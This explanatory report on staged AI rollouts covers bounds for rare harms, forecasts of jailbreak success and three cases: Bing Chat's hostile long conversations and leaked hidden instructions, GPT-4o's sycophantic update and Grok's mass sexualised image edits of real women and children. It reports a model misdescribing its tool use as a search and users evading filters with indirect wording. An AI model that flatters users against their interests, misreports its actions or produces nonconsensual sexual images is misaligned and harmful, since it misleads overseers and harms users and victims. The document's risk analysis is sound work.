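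Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of several kinds of data, tolerating a 5% chance that the loss would exceed the budget. For four kinds, it did so only about 1.2% of the time. They also applied the method to simulated data based on a six-stage release at LinkedIn. A version that saved part of the budget for later stages produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen without a formal budget.

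The method failed to control the risk when the feature's effect got worse from stage to stage, because it uses the results of earlier stages to set the size of the next. A spreading jailbreak would make the effect worse in this way. Li and colleagues also assume that giving the feature to one user doesn't affect the outcomes for others. The method is better suited to frequent, minor harms that a provider can add up, such as unwanted rude replies, than to a single output that could help someone make a weapon.

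### When no harm has appeared

For a serious harm, a provider hopes to see no cases at all during a stage. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of sessions, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A provider needs about 300,000 sessions without a case of harmful use to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000. A service with ten million sessions a day would collect that many in three days by opening the feature to 1% of its traffic. Even then, the true rate could be just under 1 in 100,000, which would mean nearly 100 harmful sessions a day after full release.

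The bound also assumes that the provider recognises every case. If its reviewers and classifiers catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. New kinds of harm are even harder to recognise. When OpenAI's researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses, they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues calculate in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that, allowing for up to ten new kinds, the audit could rule out only those with a rate above about 2.9 in 100,000. The simple bound would have been 0.43 in 100,000, almost seven times lower.

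Jailbreaks violate the assumption that sessions are independent, because an attacker can try hundreds of wordings until one works and then use it in every later session. It makes more sense to count users than sessions. If the 300,000 sessions came from 100,000 users, a stage with no jailbreaks would show only that fewer than about 3 users in 100,000 produced one in that time. At that rate, there could still be about 300 such users among ten million.

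Sharing can then raise the rate itself. If one of those people posts a method and others use it in 10,000 of ten million daily sessions, the rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the bound. The quiet stage was no evidence against this, because a method that dies out when few people have access can still spread when many do. And as long as attackers stay out of the cohort, observing more ordinary sessions will not show what attackers can do.

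### Forecasts from failed attempts

The $3/n$ bound treats every harmless answer alike, although some requests may have come close to drawing a harmful one. For example, a jailbreak that appears to fail may succeed once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) accounts for this by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it harmfully. One way to measure it is to send the same request many times and count the harmful answers.

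The team then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ requests. On a suitable scale, it follows a straight line:

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big) = c + d \ln n$$

The researchers fitted $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the line. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Extending the line gives a highest probability of about 0.6% among 10,000 requests and 2% among 100,000. A provider could therefore use 1,000 failed attempts to predict that a larger number would probably include one worth repeating.

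To study misuse, the team had a model write requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models on 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, then used the results to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

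The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each request. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

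Jones and colleagues drew the small test and the large one from the same pool of requests. They note that real attackers may adapt to the model, a case they didn't study. Once someone finds a new kind of jailbreak, later requests come from a different pool and the line no longer applies. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how successful known attacks will be at scale.

### Replaying old conversations

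OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast ordinary misbehaviour before any user has the new model. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in the new responses. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several GPT-5 models and made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

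The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The researchers had also revised those forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes.

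The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they expect they can reduce.

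Outsiders can run a similar test with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their estimates of misbehaviour were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, even though the conversations were two to three years old. The estimates were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks.

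OpenAI says that its method can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages and doesn't replace testing by people who try to break the model. Old conversations also can't show how people would use a feature that didn't exist yet. The replay regenerates a single response, so it doesn't simulate an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal. In a staged deployment, the replay may be most useful as a baseline. If the first stage produces several times the misbehaviour that the replay predicted, the provider has misunderstood something about its product and should find out what before widening the rollout.

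### What a usable expansion criterion contains

A provider can combine these methods in a five-part written criterion. The example is for a hypothetical feature that lets a chatbot write and send emails, released to 1% of a service with ten million sessions a day.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Sessions in which the feature writes a phishing email, per 100,000 sessions |
| Threshold | The sequential test above, with a new count each week; any universal jailbreak also halts the rollout |
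| Minimum sample | 300,000 sessions, plus 500 hours of attempts by paid attackers |
| Waiting time | At least 21 days, including seven days after the latest patch |
| Who decides | A named safety lead approves each expansion; the system halts access automatically |

The provider needs to know the metric's detection rate, which it can measure by adding known phishing emails to the material its reviewers see. Reviewers should also read a random sample of ordinary sessions, because a feature can pass every test its provider chose, as a GPT-4o update did in 2025, and still cause a harm that those tests didn't measure.

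The minimum sample and the waiting time guard against different mistakes. This service would reach 300,000 sessions in three days, but the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub took about three weeks to reach the prompt-sharing websites. A provider that widened access on the fourth day would know a good deal about ordinary use but almost nothing about how harmful use spreads. Each patch changes the product, so it restarts part of the wait.

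At Microsoft, a feature's owners usually decided whether to move it to the next stage. That works for crashes, which the owners want to avoid as much as anyone does. But misuse may harm people who never use the product, while a delay makes the owners miss their launch date, so someone else should approve the expansion. That person should also have to approve any change to the threshold after the rollout begins, and record the reason. Otherwise a team could raise the threshold as soon as the results came close to it.

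## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: faults that showed only in wide use

Microsoft and OpenAI each released a chatbot with a fault that their own tests had missed. Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group in February 2023 and had to restrict it ten days later. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update after four days.

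### Bing Chat's limited preview

Bing Chat opened on 7 February 2023 with a waiting list that anyone could join. Microsoft (2023) said in its launch post that it planned to "scale the preview to millions in the coming weeks". The waiting list limited how many people could use the chatbot, but those with access could talk to it for as long as they liked.

Microsoft had tested Bing Chat for months. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's document about its safety work, the company began studying GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it, in late summer 2022. Experts tried to get harmful answers out of the model alone, and later out of the finished product. Other testers used the new features without hostile intent and looked for weaknesses.

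Preview users soon found that the chatbot's replies could turn hostile in long conversations, a fault Microsoft hadn't prepared for. O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, an Associated Press report, described a growing number of people it had insulted. O'Brien was one of them. Its replies called him ugly and unathletic and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published the transcript of a two-hour conversation that, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune, left him "deeply unsettled". Users also got the chatbot to reveal internal information, including the hidden instructions that Microsoft sent to the model with every message.

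On 15 February, Microsoft explained the behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke replies that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft said the likely causes were that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations fit the way the product worked, because with each new message Microsoft gave the model the recent conversation along with the hidden instructions and search results. A hostile reply therefore became part of the text from which the model produced the next one, so one hostile reply could probably lead to another.

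Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and most people wouldn't see it. It also admitted that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". Its testers had looked for misuse of a search tool, and a two-hour personal conversation is a different use.

The preview worked well for finding faults. Within about a week, a limited group of users exposed a problem that months of testing had missed. Their ratings would have been a poor guide to it, because 71% of the ratings for AI-written answers were thumbs-up. An average like that can stay high while a small share of conversations goes badly wrong.

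The preview did less to contain the behaviour, because the published transcripts showed readers what kind of conversation drew hostile replies. Anyone already in the preview could try the same thing immediately, and people on the waiting list could try it once Microsoft admitted them. It is hard to say how many of the later cases came from copying, since a person who chatted for two hours might encounter the behaviour without having read about it.

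News coverage may also have affected the chatbot more directly. The same radio story, on WHYY's site (2023), says the chatbot began complaining to O'Brien about earlier coverage of its mistakes. Bing Chat based its replies partly on search results, so it could draw on an article about its faults in a later conversation.

### Limits on conversation length

On 17 February, Microsoft limited each user to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defines a turn as one user question and one reply from Bing. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft also made the chatbot refuse questions about itself. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that the chatbot would end the conversation even when asked "How are you?"

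Microsoft then raised the limits step by step.

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason or evidence Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit | – |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long chats confuse the model, and most users find their answer within five turns |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Enough for most people's "natural daily use" |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Part of a larger update, announced in advance |
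| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Followed a new version of the hidden instructions |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | None reported |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | No figures on long conversations |
| 28 March | 20 | 200 | A weekend trial |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | None in the announcement |

These limits worked separately from the waiting list, and Microsoft listed the two as separate safety measures. Suppose that 100,000 people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot, and that 1% of conversations run beyond 25 turns. That makes 1,000 long conversations a day. Removing half of the users would reduce the number to 500. A limit of five turns would reduce it to zero without removing anyone, and it would stay at zero even if the provider admitted ten million people.

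When Microsoft ended the waiting list for Bing Chat on 4 May, it reported over half a billion chats in 90 days (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone with a Microsoft account could now join, but the limit stayed at 20 turns per session. Four weeks later the company raised it to 30 without changing who had access.

Microsoft had already loosened the waiting list by then. According to its *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) from mid-March, people still waiting could use Bing in a Skype group if at least one member had approval. The same update added a button for sharing the chatbot's replies on social media or by a permanent link, which made its output easier to pass around while Microsoft was still limiting who could use it.

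The daily limit mattered less for hostile replies, because a user could reach 50 turns in ten short conversations. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin thought that people would reach the daily limit, by then 100 turns, only if they were "scraping or something" (using software to collect replies in bulk), according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* on 4 March 2023.

Microsoft gave little public evidence for raising the session limit. It first cited usage data showing that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports Microsoft's claim that six turns a session and 60 a day would suit the "vast majority" of users. These figures show how many people a limit inconveniences, but not whether a conversation of six or ten turns is safe.

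The technical changes had more to do with the fault. In late February, Microsoft introduced a system of tags, which gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes as a way for the model to keep track of who had written what. In Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Parakhin calls a new version of the hidden instructions a prerequisite for longer sessions. Engineers could meet that condition by finishing the new version, even if it didn't fix the problem.

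Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) reports that when Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns on 8 March, its vice president Yusuf Mehdi mentioned progress with quality but gave no measurements. The company tried 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go" and completed that increase by 28 March, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft adds a history feature in Bing Chat* (2023). Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reproduces the announcement of the 30-turn limit, which includes no supporting evidence.

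Microsoft may have known more than it published. It had software that simulated conversations with users and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones, so it could have tested long sessions privately. The most useful figure would have been the rate of hostile replies at each turn. When a provider raises a limit from 10 turns to 15, only turns 11 to 15 are new, and the provider can compare them with the earlier turns. If hostile replies are three times as common in the new turns, it can restore the 10-turn limit the same day.

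Limiting a feature to contain a fault also makes it harder to tell whether the fault has been fixed. While sessions were limited to five turns, Microsoft couldn't learn from its users whether a repair worked at the fifteenth turn. It could find out only by testing long sessions itself or by raising the limit, which may be why it raised the limit in such small steps at first.

### The GPT-4o update

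OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. On Thursday, 24 April 2025, it began sending out the faulty update, and it finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

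The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Flattery is its mildest form, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company recognised that this was a safety risk, particularly for people's mental health and for those who came to depend on the chatbot.

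*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them. The user asked directly, without any trick, so someone who was really ill could have typed the same words and received the same encouragement.

OpenAI's tests before the release had given mixed signals, and the company gave the most weight to the favourable ones.

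| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (standard sets of test questions) | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured whether users were pleased |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | They had no score to set against the others |

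OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI hadn't yet made that research part of its pre-launch tests, and the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

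### Why approval ratings rewarded the fault

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes answers like the highest-rated ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

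The effect depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose that a user asks whether to leave a secure job tomorrow to sell candles. The model can write a frank answer or a flattering one. Let $q$ be the score from the primary signal, $a$ the share of users who would approve, and $w$ the weight on approval:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Primary signal | Approval | Reward if $w$ = 0.2 | Reward if $w$ = 0.5 |
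|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer until the weight on approval passes about 0.43, and then it favours the flattering one. A team that raises the weight slightly to make the model more responsive to its users may cross that point without noticing, and so train the model to flatter people without having decided to.

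OpenAI also thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem. It had tested each change separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. If two changes had each moved $w$ from 0.2 to 0.35 on their own, neither alone would have tipped the balance in the example, but together they would have brought $w$ to 0.5.

The trial with users then repeated the mistake, because it relied on ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of approval it had just trained the model to win. More users wouldn't have helped. If flattery raised the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82%, OpenAI would have needed about 6,400 ratings in each group to detect the change, according to the formula that Microsoft's Office teams used for their trials. A trial of that size would probably have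 given OpenAI solid statistical evidence in favour of the worse model.

The timing of ratings made the problem worse, because people rate an answer within seconds, when praise feels good and they can't yet know whether the candle business will fail. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret the advice they received, but less when someone grows dependent on the chatbot and stays satisfied.

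A provider therefore needs at least one measurement that flattery can't improve. For example, it could ask the model about plans with known flaws and count how often the model points them out. Trained reviewers could also read a sample of conversations without seeing the users' ratings.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise was to block a launch over behaviour problems, including hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, unreliability and faults of personality. It would do so even if the evidence was only indirect or a matter of judgement, and even if the trial with users looked good. Under that rule, the expert testers' unease in April could have been enough to stop the update.

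OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, improve its user trials and give more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which is more informative than a thumbs-down rating. But like Microsoft's Office volunteers, they may be unrepresentative. They may differ from people who ask a chatbot for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said had become more common within a year.

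Finally, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had no particular reason to watch for a change.

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. They can see announcements, published test results and alpha phases, but they usually can't see a decision to block a launch unless the company discloses it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months after the rollback, compared OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions up to then. OpenAI's later work on replaying old conversations, with forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, suggests that the company did broaden its testing, but doesn't show whether a bad forecast would stop a release that users liked.

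### What a smaller release would have changed

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. If OpenAI had given it to a random 1% of them for the same few days, about five million people would have had the sycophantic model, and the harm would have been much smaller. It would have stayed almost entirely within that group, because it didn't depend on a technique that users had to learn from each other.

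It is less certain that OpenAI would have noticed the fault. The trial before the launch was already a small stage, and its results had encouraged OpenAI to go ahead. A second small stage with the same measurements would probably have looked just as good. After the full release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and users complained about the model's behaviour. Many people had received the same change at once and could compare what they saw. In a small trial, users have fewer people to compare answers with, so someone who gets a flattering answer may think the praise is deserved.

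Still, detecting the fault didn't require millions of users. If one answer in 20 had been clearly sycophantic, a reviewer who read 100 random answers would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI had enough users in its trial but measured the wrong thing. A longer or larger stage would have helped only if someone had also read the conversations looking for sycophancy.

The limited release of Bing Chat revealed the fault mainly because users published what they saw. Others learned from those accounts how to provoke it, much as jailbreaks spread through forum posts. Admitting people more slowly would only have delayed this. The limit on turns was effective with both new and experienced users, because even someone who knew how to start a two-hour quarrel had to stop after five turns.

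A similar limit would not have worked for GPT-4o, because a single flattering answer can do harm. OpenAI could instead restore an earlier version that people had used for weeks. Microsoft had no earlier Bing Chat to restore, so it had to either close the preview or restrict what people could do in it.

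## Grok's image editing: a feature opened to everyone at once

Microsoft and OpenAI missed faults that their tests weren't designed to find, but the warnings about Grok came months before the worst of the harm. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025, any X user could mention Grok's public account in a post and ask it to alter a photograph. In the last days of December, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in sexual poses. Grok did so and published the results. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

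X did not release Grok's image editing to a small group first. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users made only 22% of the images before X began to charge for the feature, so most came from free accounts. Just before Christmas, X had also added a button that let people edit any image on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

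Grok had this ability before the button was added. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article in which the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly remove women's clothes from images on X. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) mentions several other unheeded warnings, including sexual deepfakes of celebrities that Grok's video generator made at launch. The surge came seven months after the 404 Media article. A trial of a few weeks in the summer of 2025 could have revealed the fault, but probably not how many people would eventually use it.

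### Requests and results in public replies

Someone who uses a separate "nudify" app has to find the app, make the image and then post it on social media. On X, the request and the result both appeared under the victim's post. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, calls this a "one-stop shop" for abuse, because the abuser can be sure the victim will see the image among her replies.

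*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the posts were replies, and nearly all of those were written by someone other than the author of the original post. Anyone reading the thread could see a request that worked and what it produced, then repeat it under another photograph.

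AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub data took weeks to spread from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites, but each successful request to Grok publicly showed other users what to ask. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot on X generally, found that it typically answered in under three minutes.

There is some direct evidence of copying. *Grok'd*, a short analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were almost identical. But CIR had to search by keyword, which favours similar requests, and people who want the same simple thing often ask for it in the same few words.

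### What the counts measured

Several groups counted the images independently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
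| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images from 8,500 requesters, classified by an AI model | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million images |
| *New York Times* | 31 December–8 January | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, classified by two AI models | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
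| Oh | 24 hours in the week of 7 January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

CCDH's estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH extrapolated from a sample to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. The sample was large enough that chance has little effect on the 65% figure, but the estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives about 23,000 in total, with a 95% range from chance alone of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classification would widen that range.

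None of these totals is a count of victims. CCDH classed an image as sexualised if, for example, it showed someone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not that person had consented, and some people had edited pictures of themselves. The totals also leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

Only the *New York Times* data show growth. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about 14 times as many. These figures cover all images, but about half of those in Bouchaud's earlier sample already showed people in minimal attire, so the number of sexualised images probably grew at a similar rate. CCDH and Oh each give a total for one period, which can't show whether the numbers were rising or falling. None of the counts records who learned from whom, so they can't be used to calculate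 a reproduction number.

### Copying, celebrities and news coverage

No published study seems to have tested whether users copied one another or responded to press attention, but the order of events gives some clues. According to Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation*, adult-content creators started the trend by having Grok sexualise their own photos for marketing, and others almost immediately made similar requests about women who hadn't agreed. The Quint, an Indian news site, dates the rise in requests to 27 December and counts hundreds by 30 December. Interest then rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

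The French government complained after all of this, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January. The January coverage therefore can't have started the surge, though it may well have enlarged it. Posts from famous accounts are another rival explanation. Musk's post reached a huge audience at once, and one creator's posts about Grok drew 30 million impressions on 2 January alone, according to esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*. If most people learned of the feature from a few such accounts, hiding ordinary users' results would have done little to slow the surge.

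*Asking Grok* gives a further reason to doubt that copying explains everything. Most people called on Grok only once, and its replies seemed to interest mainly the person who asked. However, the study isn't about image editing, and someone can learn from a reply without sharing it.

X could settle much of this with its own records. It could hide Grok's edited images from a random group of users and see whether that group made fewer requests than other users. Outsiders have far less data. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images on the platform.

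### The paywall

The company first blamed its users. On 3 January Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He also denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok, according to San Antonio Express-News' *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). xAI had said nothing. Grok had posted an apology for sexualising two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) reports that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it.

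X seemed to be blocking some requests by 6 January, but Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) found that people got around the blocks with indirect wording. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images then fell sharply, and verified users made virtually all of the new ones.

The paywall alone couldn't have been enough. If verified users had continued as before and nobody had subscribed for access, Grok would still have produced about 970,000 images in nine days, three times as many as before the surge. Anyone could also still use the website without logging in.

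A paywall limits a feature to people who will pay, whether or not they can be trusted. Someone determined to humiliate a former partner may be more willing to pay than someone who wants a funny picture. CIR sees one advantage in a paywall, because billing details make abusers easier to identify and make it harder for them to return after a ban. That helps only if the company bans them. Charging for the feature also falls well short of vetting users, because X didn't ask subscribers what they wanted it for.

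### Blocks on real people and limits by country

On 14 or 15 January, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire had already fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, so X must have begun filtering before the announcement. Grok stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. NBC News found that the block didn't cover Grok's app, its website or its tab inside X, where users could still make images that undressed people.

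That same week, Musk announced that X would block such images in countries where they are illegal, PBS reported. The block depends on the user's location, so a man in a country without such a law could still edit a photograph of a woman in a country that has one. The standalone app continued to generate explicit images.

Nine reporters tested Grok's new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They told Grok that the people in the photographs hadn't consented. According to Malwarebytes, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts and, five days later, for 29 of 43. With so few prompts, the lower rate could be chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused the same requests. Grok's public account was nevertheless no longer posting such images in large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized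 images*.

Some abuse continued. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes a gap in the safeguards. NewsX reports that an NBC News review in April found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X in the previous month. X replied that it prohibits using its tools to undress real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that more such material later appeared on Grok's website and disappeared after journalists asked about it.

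### Investigations and the EU ban

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) says that Ofcom is considering whether X failed to do this before it introduced or modified Grok. Like the EU's Code of Practice, though, this duty doesn't stop a company from launching a feature to everyone at once.

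By October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision. It says a gap in the Act prevents it from investigating images that people make in the standalone Grok service. It also says xAI, now called SpaceXAI, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there around the time the investigation opened. That seems inconsistent with Reuters' results, unless the block was easy to get around or didn't apply everywhere.

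The European Commission ordered X in January to preserve its documents about Grok, and is investigating the company under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026) treats the outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". xAI had also signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which AI Forensics says commits it to identifying the risk of these images.

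In December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones.

Some governments moved faster. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, though Indonesia later lifted its ban. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

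### Whether a staged release would have slowed it

If X had given the feature to a random 1% of accounts, and their users had behaved like everyone else, they would have made about 18,000 sexualised images of women in those nine days instead of 1.8 million. Anyone could still have been a victim, because restricting who can use the feature doesn't restrict whose photographs they edit. And if the results had stayed public, everyone else would have known what to ask for by the time they got access.

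X could have found the fault with even fewer users. Half of all images showed people in minimal attire, so an employee who looked at ten at random would have seen about five such images. X could also have read about the problem as early as May, but it needed someone with the authority to hold the feature back.

If outputs had been private, victims would not have found the images under their own posts, and there would have been no public demonstrations. It is much less certain that fewer people would have made such images. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X's public replies, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't say the conversations were a random sample, but they show that people made such images without a public audience.

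The case for a cap on edits is weaker. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 people, an average of 2.4 each over eight days. The true average must be higher because the sample was incomplete, but a limit of five edits a day would probably not have affected most of these people. The limit would still have slowed the most prolific accounts, which CIR found were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in the hour it studied.

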